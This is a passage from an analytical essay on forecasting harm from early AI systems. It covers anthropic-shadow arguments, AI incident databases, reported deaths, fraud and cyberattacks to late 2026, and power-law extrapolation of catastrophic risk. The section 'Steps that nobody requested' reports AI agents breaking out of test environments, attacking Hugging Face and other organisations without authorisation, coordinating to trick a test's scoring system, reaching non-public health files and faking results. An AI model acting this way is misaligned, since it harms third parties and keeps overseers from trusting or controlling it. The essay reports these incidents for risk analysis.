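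The narrow class also has consequences that are hard to accept. Thomas quotes a 2005 article in which Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the Earth's long survival can't rule out, with 99% confidence, that something typically sterilises a neighbourhood like ours every 1,000 years. At that rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4 billion years would be about e^(−4,000,000). The observable universe has far too few planets for even one to be likely to last that long, so the argument works only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.

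Selection does matter for questions about planets in general. We can't infer from the Earth's mild climate that most planets are mild, since we could not have lived on a harsh one. But a forecast of AI harm concerns the risk on this planet, and if some planets are more dangerous than others, long survival gives a planet's inhabitants more reason to think theirs is safe.

### Checking a record for the bias

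Some forecasters test how much the anthropic shadow could change an estimate instead of arguing about whether it exists. Thomas describes a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that did this for the natural extinction risk of *Homo sapiens*. If the risk is μ a year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−μT). Over 200,000 years, survival is about a million times as likely at a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million as at 1 in 14,000, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated 1 in 14,000 as an upper estimate.

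They then considered that a species may need a long time to produce anyone able to date fossils. Any such observer will find that its species has already survived that long, so their method doesn't count those years as evidence. If it takes 100,000 years, for example, only the other 100,000 of the 200,000 years count, and the upper estimate doubles to 1 in 7,000. If it takes the whole 200,000, the record provides no evidence about the risk.

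Thomas objects that surviving long enough to produce observers is evidence of a low risk, and that counting this evidence restores the original estimate. But even if he is wrong, the method still gives a low estimate for inventions. People could write lists of inventions centuries before anyone built a nuclear weapon, so nobody had to survive all ten threatening inventions to be able to count them. If the first two came too early for anyone to keep a record, eight would still count, and the estimate would be 1/18, or 5.6%, instead of 4.5%. The estimate would be 50% only if surviving all ten had been necessary for anyone to exist who could think about risk, whereas it was necessary only for the particular people alive today.

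Evidence from beyond the Earth can also avoid the survival filter. Astronomers look for asteroids with telescopes, so they don't have to rely on craters, and they can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the nearby part of the galaxy. The Moon keeps its craters much longer than the Earth does, but Ćirković and colleagues say scientists can't yet date enough of them. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to estimate how often whole regions of space are destroyed. If this happened often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

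Direct signs of the filter are harder to find. Ćirković and colleagues point out that nearly all of the Earth's largest craters are old, as we would expect if a recent giant impact would have prevented us from evolving. But we would expect the same without a filter, because most of the Earth's history is in the distant past and so most rare events happened then.

Physicists faced this problem when some people feared that a particle accelerator could set off a change in the vacuum of space that would destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays with far more energy than any accelerator could produce have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should give us no comfort, because nobody would be here if a collision had ever gone wrong, while Thomas's reasoning implies that it should give us a lot.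 The accelerator also had an advantage that AI lacks, because the dangerous kind of collision had already happened many times in nature.

### Near misses and recent dangers

Freitas-Groff worries that observers tend to live where long-running natural risks are low compared with recent man-made ones. A forecaster who uses asteroids as a benchmark for AI might then start with too low an estimate of AI's risk. He thinks the man-made risks in his collection, such as nuclear war and engineered germs, are too recent for survival to have filtered them much.

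He is probably right, but recency alone doesn't establish his claim. If nuclear weapons had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, 92% of possible histories would have survived the first 80 years, so filtering out the other 8% couldn't distort the record much. At 5% a year, fewer than 2% would have survived. His claim therefore assumes that the yearly risk was low, which is part of what a forecaster wants to find out. Our survival makes 5% a year implausible only if survival counts as evidence about the risk, which believers in the anthropic shadow deny.

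The strength of the shadow also depends on whether a disaster would have killed everyone. Turchin lists nuclear war among the disasters that the shadow may have led us to underestimate. Yet a nuclear war in 1983 would probably have left many survivors, who would have recorded it. By the formula, if the war had killed half of humanity, the record would understate the risk by a factor of two at most.

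Near misses are useful here because people survive them by definition. Suppose a serious false alarm happens in half of all decades, and each one has a 10% chance of leading to a war that kills everyone. Survivors would find a false alarm in 0.45/0.95 = 47% of decades, which is close to the true rate. But the list of alarms doesn't directly show how close each one came to war. Ten alarms without a war could mean that humanity was lucky ten times or that the safeguards work well. Treating each alarm like a harmless invention again gives an estimated 4.5% chance that the next one leads to war, and this estimate depends just as much on the prior.

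*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) accepts the anthropic shadow but argues that it usually shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only ten to 100, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin is more concerned about "anthropic fragility". If the Earth has avoided a sterilising catastrophe by luck, one may be long overdue, and a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts a balloon. He applies this to global warming. If he is right, any technology that disturbs a natural system is more dangerous than its own record suggests. But the argument depends on attributing our survival to luck. If survival is evidence of stability, as Thomas holds, there is less reason to think that a small disturbance could cause such a catastrophe.

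Survival has not filtered the record of AI accidents so far, because no AI system before 2026 could plausibly have killed everyone. Gaps in that record have other causes, such as companies keeping their failures quiet.

### Expecting a disaster because we will survive

The anthropic shadow normally concerns the past, but Karlin extends it to the future in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. If superhuman AI is coming soon and will probably kill everyone, the worlds that survive will tend to be those in which something delayed AI. Karlin argues that we probably live in one of those worlds. He therefore thinks we should take seriously the possibility of a disaster before the early 2030s that kills many people but not everyone and sets AI back by years or decades.

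He describes two main forms this could take. Terrorists might use AI to make a germ, and the resulting pandemic could turn the whole world against AI. Or the US and China might fight over Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. He guesses that a conventional war would delay superhuman AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. Although the argument starts from superhuman AI, it would raise the expected harm from early AI systems, since one of these could help make the germ.

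The obvious objection is that we can't use our survival as evidence before we have survived. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. A disaster delays AI in ten of them, and humanity survives in eight of those ten. Nothing delays AI in the other 90, and humanity survives in 18 of them. The disaster therefore occurs in eight of the 26 futures with survivors, or 31%. Survivors who look back should not be surprised to find a disaster in their past. But for people who don't yet know which future they are in, the chance of the disaster is still 10%.

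Karlin infers survival, rather than simply assuming it, from the strong self-sampling assumption. This holds that we should reason as if our present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, past, present and future. The surviving worlds may contain vast numbers of people for a very long time, so nearly all moments of experience would belong to them.

This would be a good argument if we didn't know the date, but we do. All 100 futures share the same present, so a randomly chosen moment in the present leads to survival in 26 of them and to the delaying disaster in ten, however many people live later. If only one future is real, self-sampling supports the opposite conclusion, because being alive this early would be very unlikely if trillions of people were still to come.

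The argument could work if the survivors ran many simulations of our time. Most people who seem to live in the 2020s would then be simulated by survivors, and the 31% would be the relevant figure. Karlin mentions simulated ancestors but admits that nobody knows whether they would have experiences. A forecast made this way would depend on guesses about how many such simulations there will be, and on whether they repeat the survivors' real history.

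One reader of the post argued that if a delay has to work by adding observers before advanced AI arrives, five years would add too few. The delay would have to last something like 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilisation. Another reader complained that people who would laugh at the idea that God protects humanity from extinction take the same idea seriously when it has a technical name.

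Karlin concedes that the self-sampling assumption may be false, that AI may turn out to be safe or far away, and that the worlds that survive may be the ones that pressed ahead quickly. He treats some odd facts as possible signs of the shadow, such as the concentration of chip-making on an island that two great powers might fight over. But anyone who looks for strange coincidences after the fact will find some.

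He puts the chance of a war between the US and China by 2050 at between 10% and 50%. He bases this on ordinary evidence, such as China's military build-up and past conflicts between rising and established powers, so the forecast doesn't depend on whether survival has filtered the record.

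## What early AI systems have damaged so far

The record of AI accidents is free of survivorship bias, but it has large gaps. Outsiders know mainly what journalists have reported and what companies have chosen to disclose. As of December 2026, the known damage includes deaths in which AI may have played a part, a great deal of fraud, and break-ins to company and government computer systems. AI agents carried out some of these break-ins without being told to attack. No event in the record comes close to the death toll of the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana*.

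### What the incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database archives press reports about AI mishaps, and anyone can submit an entry. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. Going by the numbers in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), the database added 101 entries from August to October 2025. Atherton's later roundups list 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 for May to July 2026, and the numbering implies 109 for the three months between. By mid-November 2026 the database had reached number 1828, about 210 more than at the end of July. The monthly rate had therefore risen from about 34 to about 60 in a year.

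The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 19,565 entries on 2 December 2026. Its software scans world news and adds about 30 entries a day, or some 2,700 in three months. OECD pages listed the total as 17,048 in mid-September and 18,935 on 10 November, so it grew by about 34 a day between those dates and by 29 a day after that. By this count, harm did not accelerate during the autumn, when the other database was growing fastest.

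The two counts differ so much partly because they define harm differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI led to actual harm, including breaches of copyright, and a hazard as an event in which AI could plausibly lead to harm. Of the 17 newest entries in the monitor on 2 December, nine were hazards. One of these, filed under "Physical (death)", was a warning by Elon Musk that AI could drive humanity extinct.

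Language models sort the articles into entries, and they make mistakes that a person might not. The OECD says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can be counted twice. In the summer of 2026, researchers were still testing whether such models are consistent enough for this work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight of them with expert reviewers.

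People choose the entries in the AI Incident Database, so its counts also depend on what those people look for. Atherton became curious about fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier ones. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Some of the new entries describe events from 2020 and 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also notes that the totals for past years keep changing. Atherton warns readers not to treat his groupings as measures of how often harms occur.

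Neither count adjusts for how much people use AI. If incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter, but a forecaster who looks only at the total will think AI is becoming more dangerous. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. Forecasters can divide self-driving taxi accidents by miles driven, but there is no equally good unit for chatbot use.

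The counts also don't measure severity. A theft of billions of dollars and a fake photograph of two South Korean actors on a date each add one entry. The counts are useful for finding cases and seeing which kinds of harm reach the press. In Atherton's batch, the largest groups were scams and impersonation (27 entries), political influence (25), and false citations and other errors in formal documents (19).

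### Deaths, injuries and harm to users

Atherton's list includes several deaths, though nearly every entry's title contains the word "reportedly" or "allegedly". A web developer in Montreal died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and an AI-generated video allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide in Texas. ChatGPT allegedly helped someone plan a mass shooting at Florida State University and reportedly helped someone plan a stabbing that injured three pupils in Finland. A surgical navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. The worst case may be a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, which reportedly involved an AI targeting system. If the system chose the target, that strike could outweigh all the other deaths on the list, but officers also had a part in the decision.

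A list of suicides among chatbot users is weak evidence of whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 500 million chatbot users at average risk, about 45,000 would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would leave behind conversations that seem to implicate the chatbot. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, 450 more users would die each year, but no collection of press reports could reveal an increase that small. Only studies that compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots could settle the question.

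Harm to living people is easier to establish, but often no easier to count. School pupils have made fake nude pictures of classmates. Florida police reportedly arrested a crab fisherman after a false facial recognition match, and Discord's automatic moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The 12 entries on sexual images surely miss most cases, because victims have good reason to avoid journalists.

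### Money

Fraud is the best-documented loss. In September, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people for a romance scam that used voice-changing software, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The scam took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 victims, or about $1,400 each. But romance scams are much older than AI, and some of these victims would have lost money without the software. The damage AI did is the extra money the scam took because of the software, and nobody has measured that amount.

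The problem is clearest in the largest cryptocurrency theft. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange, more than four times the previous record. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported on 30 October that there was no evidence of AI in the attack. Four days later, The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported the company's finding that the thieves had used several means, including a compromised internal AI tool, fake job interviews and malicious software. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea's government disputes this.

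Whether a single incident is attributed to AI can therefore change the known damage from AI by $6.3 billion. The final loss will be smaller than that either way. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and that the company covered customers' losses itself.

Official statistics, including the FBI's loss totals, cover cyberattacks of every kind and do not separate out those involving AI. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

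### Break-ins by people with AI

Several governments have blamed AI for recent attacks but have not published most of their evidence. A breach of Canada's export permit system affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations. Canadian officials attributed a wider series of intrusions to "AI-enabled tools" but have not explained what evidence points to AI (Computer Crime Research Center, *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System*, 2026). Bell Canada blamed an "agentic threat actor" for a breach that exposed customers' contact details and account numbers (National Herald, *Cyber breach affects 125,000 documents on Canada's export permit system*).

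In late November a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that pensions and benefits continued as normal and that the department had no evidence of stolen personal data. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. In Spain's first reported data breach by an AI agent, the agent altered personal records and reached invoices. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes an official at the country's data protection authority who said the information came from the victim's own notification and did not establish a trend.

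Better evidence of a trend comes from companies that respond to breaches. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, which some in the industry call "Black October". Most reported large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Kroll handled 72% more incidents than a year earlier, and Booz Allen Hamilton handled 27% more. Sygnia turned away as many victims in one day as it had from January to June.

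ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* reports that Sophos and Huntress had no increase in incidents. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but over the whole year, and severe attacks did not increase. Some of the larger figures count calls for help, so a victim that calls four firms before finding one to take the case may be counted four times. The firms also sell protection against the threat they describe, but salesmanship alone doesn't easily explain increases at so many competitors. Breaches probably did rise sharply in October, though it is less certain how much of the rise was due to AI.

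The NCSC also saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. It found that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the coming rise in incidents was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". If he is right, we can use past cyberattacks to predict what the next ones will do, but not reliably how many there will be.

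### Steps that nobody requested

In other cases the AI company's own agents did the damage, with no criminal involved. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in separate test environments. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked together over several days on ways to trick the test's scoring system.

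These numbers describe the size of the attack. The damage seems to have been modest for an operation on that scale. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as the independent investigation. One subject of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) is what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based the independent report on six days at OpenAI's premises. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

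Other laboratories had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, after a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. AI Central's newsletter *The Tireless Threat* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, which Google disclosed in September. In late October, agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff.

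All these cases happened in deliberate tests of what the agents would do, often hacking tests, which makes the behaviour less surprising. That explanation fits the Australian case less well. AI Central reports that an OpenAI agent, apparently working on a research task, gained access to public and non-public files in a database of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and wrote files to an internal server. The activity went back to at least March 2026, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September. OpenAI's agents had also posted 53 images from users on public websites, and the company could not work out whose they were.

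Ordinary office use has produced smaller incidents. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes one at Meta in March. An employee asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Someone followed its advice and exposed a large amount of data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. Meta found no misuse of the data.

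METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is enough to show a pattern, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many million tasks agents completed in the same period. The list must also be incomplete, since the public learned of the Australian and Google cases only months after they happened. Some incidents from autumn 2026 will probably come to light in 2027.

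### A trial that found little effect

The record contains no case of the harm that worries many experts most, a pathogen made with AI's help. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested an early part of that process by comparing laboratory novices who had access to AI with others who had none. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

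Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could detect only a very large effect. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial this size would probably not have shown it clearly. The result is good evidence that the models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI helps the rare beginner who nearly succeeds alone, or trained biologists, who were not in the study.

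The trial also used models from mid-2025. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grew more than twentyfold between then and December 2026. But handling cells and liquids takes practice that advice can't fully replace. Nobody can tell from this trial how much the newer models would help.

### Compared with earlier technologies

AI has so far killed few people per user compared with other technologies in their early years. American cars killed about 4,000 people in 1913, when there were roughly 1.3 million cars, or about three deaths per 1,000 cars. At that rate, 500 million chatbot users would mean about 1.5 million deaths a year. Even if AI were entirely to blame for every death on Atherton's list, the true number of deaths would have to be thousands of times the known number to come near 1.5 million.

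The comparison is less favourable to AI if we count years instead of users. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026. Cars had hurt very few people four years after their invention because few people owned one, but thalidomide did its damage in about the same time. If AI's main harm is spread as thinly as the harm from leaded petrol was, four years of press reports would not reveal it.

The financial damage is also within the range of what computers have done without AI. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which used no AI, did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. The Binance theft was smaller, and AI was only one of the means used. But agents have been in wide use for only a year or two, so it is too early to compare them with mature industries.

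This evidence supports the first premise of the argument from past technologies, extended to AI, that the measured damage has been limited. It doesn't establish that the damage is typical of any class. The incident counts depend too much on editors and definitions to give a base rate, and AI's share of the blame is least clear in the most serious deaths and losses.

### Has harm arisen this way before?

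Computers did things their owners didn't want long before AI agents existed. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program he meant to spread quietly through the early internet. It copied itself far more than he intended and disabled several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the network. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Both programs followed fixed instructions, and an engineer could afterwards point to the mistake, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal and found their own way to reach it.

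Human employees are a closer precedent for harm that nobody ordered. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Nobody at the top had to order it, just as nobody at OpenAI ordered an attack on another company. The fraud went on for more than a decade, however, and each employee who took part risked dismissal or prosecution. The AI agents faced neither risk, and hundreds joined in within a week.

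Software has spread out of control before, and workers have broken rules to meet targets. Early AI systems are new in combining the two, with the speed of a program and an employee's freedom to choose how to do the job. Forecasters can learn from both records, for example about how long such behaviour goes unnoticed, but neither record gives a rate for the combination.

### How each side reads the record

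People who expect AI to cause familiar kinds of damage can cite nearly everything criminals have done with it as evidence. The scams are old ones, and Horne attributes the rise in cyberattacks to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years. Kapoor and Narayanan think even the accidents with agents support their view, because the public found out while the harm was still small. On this view, the remedies are also familiar: better security and more careful testing.

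Several of the people who study the agents most closely disagree. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing for Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They are concerned less about how much was lost than about hundreds of agents joining an attack nobody had ordered.

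The two sides mostly accept the same facts, and the size of the damage favours the first side. But at Hugging Face the barriers around the test failed, and the harm stayed limited largely because the agents were only trying to get a test score. Unlike the safety a steamboat inspector provides, this kind depends on what the next agents are trying to do. The Australian case also seems to weaken the claim that small accidents give people time to react, because about six months passed between the first known activity and OpenAI's warning to the government.

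## What small AI harms say about large ones

Most AI incidents so far have done little damage. Expecting the same of the next few thousand is much riskier if AI harm has a fat tail, meaning that a rare incident can do thousands of times more damage than a typical one. It would be sound if harms varied as people's heights do, since nobody is a thousand times taller than average.

### How a typical event can mislead

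Under a power law whose smallest event has size 1, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

where α is the exponent. The median is 2^(1/α), and the mean is α/(α − 1) as long as α is above 1. Events larger than x do a share x^(1−α) of the expected damage.

| Exponent | Median event | Mean event | Chance of exceeding 1,000 | Share of damage from events above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
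| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | Nearly all |

The median hardly changes from one row to the next, while the chance of a huge event changes by a factor of 1,000. At an exponent of 1.1, the largest 1 in 2,000 events cause half the damage, and a short record will probably include none of them. In a record of 50 events at this exponent, the largest typically has a size of about 50, and the average is about 4.5, less than half the true mean of 11.

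At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the average of the record tends to keep rising as events are added. Real disasters can't kill more than about 8 billion people, so their mean is finite. Steinhardt's catastrophes have an exponent of about 1, which means a disaster ten times as large is ten times as rare. If that curve held from one death to 8 billion, the mean would be 1 + ln(8 × 10⁹), or about 24 deaths. Disasters that kill between 100 million and a billion people would add as much to that mean as accidents that kill between one and ten.

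### Do disasters follow power laws?

Many kinds of harm follow a power law over part of their range. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over the 50 years to 2008 and found an exponent of about 1.4. (Papers often quote the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one.) This means that if one death toll is a thousand times another, attacks at least that deadly are about 16,000 times as rare. Roughly the same power law fits attacks as different as stabbings and hijacked aircraft.

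Clauset and his co-authors suggested a possible reason why deaths per attack follow a power law. Suppose the number of people a plot could kill grows with planning time t as e^(at), while the share of plots that police have not yet uncovered shrinks as e^(−bt). The chance that an attack kills more than x people is then x^(−b/a), a power law with exponent b/a.

If this is right, early AI systems could change the exponent as well as the number of attacks. An AI that let plotters plan twice as fast would double a and cut the exponent from 1.4 to 0.7. An attack a thousand times as deadly as another would then be only about 130 times as rare. AI that helped police uncover plots twice as fast would cancel the effect. We can't tell from past attacks which of these effects will be larger.

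The exponent for terrorism has drifted over time, from as low as 0.75 in some periods to as high as 1.75 in others. With an exponent of 0.75, an attack that kills a thousand times as many people is about 180 times as rare. With an exponent of 1.75, it is about 180,000 times as rare. The estimate also depends on the fitting method. Two analyses of the same list of 118 wars between 1816 and 1980 found exponents of about 0.4 and 0.8.

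A lognormal curve, which describes quantities whose logarithms follow a bell curve, can also look just like a power law over a limited range. Corral and González compared power-law and lognormal fits for 15 sets of geophysical data. Californian earthquakes followed a power law as far as the records went, but lognormal curves with a cut-off fitted wildfires and sinkholes better. Wildfire sizes must have some kind of cut-off because the amount of forest is limited.

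A power law is reasonable for predicting events somewhat larger than those on record. Extending the curve for terrorist attacks to 8 billion deaths gives about three chances in a billion of extinction over 50 years, but this assumes the same curve holds for an attack more than two million times as deadly as that of 11 September 2001.

### Eight billion deaths from a few dozen incidents

In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried the same extrapolation with far less data. He took the AI Incident Database, worked out how many people each incident had killed, and fitted several curves to the numbers. He then read off the yearly chance that AI would kill 8 billion people:

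| Curve | Deaths AI caused directly | Direct and indirect deaths | Deaths plus people "repressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pareto (a power law) | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

None of these curves passes a statistical test of fit. The zeros are presumably values too small for the software to register, since the normal and lognormal curves never quite reach zero. The answer is therefore either one in 10,000 or practically nothing, depending on the curve, and we can't tell from the data which curve to use.

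Freitas-Groff says there were at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and fewer than ten by most reasonable counts. His fits also give a higher probability of AI killing everyone in a single year than over the history of all AI companies since 1982. This is impossible, and he calls it a fluke of the fitting.

Even someone who knew that AI deaths follow a power law would have the same trouble. The standard error of an exponent α estimated from n events is about α/√n. With 25 fatal incidents and an estimated exponent of 1, the 95% range is roughly 0.6 to 1.4. If the smallest fatal incident kills one person, that range puts the chance that a given fatal incident kills 8 billion between one in 900,000 and one in 70 trillion.

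The estimate improves quickly for smaller disasters but remains rough. The chance that a fatal incident kills more than 100 people, for example, would be between 0.2% and 6%. With data on 2,500 incidents, the range for 8 billion deaths would narrow from a factor of about 80 million to about six. But these estimates assume that the curve continues past the largest recorded event, which small incidents can't establish, however many are recorded.

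### A power law drawn through forecasts

A forecaster can also fit a power law to predictions instead of deaths. One analyst did this with Metaculus forecasts of smaller AI catastrophes and estimated a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction wipes out humanity before 2100.

Extrapolating from forecasts has an advantage over fitting past deaths, because forecasters can allow for what AI may be able to do in the future. But nobody can yet check their forecasts, and any mistakes in them carry over into the result. The extrapolation then adds its own uncertainty. The word "malfunction" presumably also excludes harm from people who use AI as a weapon.

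The analyst thinks a power law probably overstates the risk of extinction. Under a power law, a disaster that has killed 4 billion people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as one that has killed 8 billion is to reach 16 billion, which is more people than exist. The real probability must drop to zero for death tolls larger than the world's population, and records of wars and epidemics suggest that it starts to fall faster than a power law before that point.

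Uncertainty about the exponent, by contrast, raises the estimated risk of a large disaster, so an estimate based only on the best guess for the exponent is too low. If the exponent is exactly 1.5, a disaster a thousand times as large is about 1/32,000 as likely. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the larger disaster is on average about 1/2,000 as likely, which is about 16 times the first figure. Nearly all of that average comes from the lower exponent.

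Doubts about whether the power law applies at all matter even more. A critic of the estimate, who put the overall chance of extinction from AI at about 30%, said that other models would largely determine the answer even for someone 99% sure of the power law. If those models give 30%, the combined chance is 99% of 0.004% plus 1% of 30%, or about 0.3%, some 76 times the original figure. The 30% was an off-the-cuff guess, so the new figure isn't reliable either, but the calculation shows how much the 0.004% depends on confidence that a single curve applies.

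### Everyone or no one

The same critic argued that no single smooth curve joins small harms to extinction, because superintelligent AI will either kill everyone or kill nobody. Power laws tend to describe mixtures of many different events, such as all wars or all disasters, but superintelligence would be one event with one cause.

The critic's and the analyst's numbers are incompatible. The critic roughly guessed a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that it would then cause extinction, or 6% overall. The analyst answered with an exponent of 1.6, the average of those fitted to battle deaths. At that exponent, a disaster that kills everyone is only 10^(−1.6), or 2.5%, as likely as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. A 6% chance of extinction would then imply a 239% chance of the smaller disaster.

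Since no probability can exceed 100%, either the 6% or the curve must be wrong. The critic kept the 6% and rejected the curve, estimating only around a 0.1% chance that an AI disaster would kill about a tenth of humanity. The arithmetic doesn't show which to reject, but anyone who gives extinction a high probability needs to explain why intermediate disasters would be so rare. One coherent explanation is that a superintelligence that could overpower some people could probably overpower everyone.

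Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a simple mathematical version of a threshold. Let c be some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or its ability to act alone. The loss is

loss = 0 if c is below a critical value, and g(c) if it is above

where g(c) can be very large. If c varies at random near the critical value, the chance of an enormous loss is nearly the same as the chance of crossing. A record from below the threshold contains no losses at all, so it gives no idea of what lies above it. Perrier recommends that developers monitor how close c is to the threshold, but concedes that what c should measure is an open question.

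In the model, large harms come without warning only if losses are already huge just past the threshold. Perrier's main theorem assumes this, but in his worked example the system's departure from its safe state grows gradually, as the square root of the distance past the threshold. A system like that would cause small harms before large ones, and people might have time to react.

Early AI systems will not kill everyone, but the harm they do could still jump once they pass some threshold. Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps, and that a novice with AI completes each step with probability p. The chance of completing all ten is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% when p is 50%, 11% when p is 80%, and 60% when p is 95%. If AI's advice improved steadily, novices would fail for years, and then the number of successes would rise sharply. No casualties would be recorded for most of that time, although tests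 of each step would show the danger growing.

### Scenarios where there is no record

Insurers sometimes have to estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. The American terrorism-insurance programme, for example, sends them descriptions of invented attacks. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium explodes at a named corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The wind carries the contamination about ten kilometres north-east. Each insurer has to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and the medical care of workers in the area.

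In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a repeated process for imagining AI catastrophes and estimating their risk. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each round of the process moves a possible catastrophe from the third category to the second. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost. The organisers add the results to the estimates for past catastrophes, publish them, and commission another story.

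The basic calculation is

expected yearly loss = sum of (yearly rate × average loss) over observed and imagined events

The figures in this example are invented:

| Event | Yearly rate | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents, already observed | 10 | $50 million | $0.5 billion |
| Imagined attack on a power grid | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Imagined pandemic | 0.001 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

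An analyst who counts only the observed events estimates losses of $0.5 billion, a fifth of the total. Most analysts will have some idea of the other dangers. If they include a share π of the imagined losses, their estimate is too low by (1 − π) times those losses, which is $1.5 billion when π is 25%.

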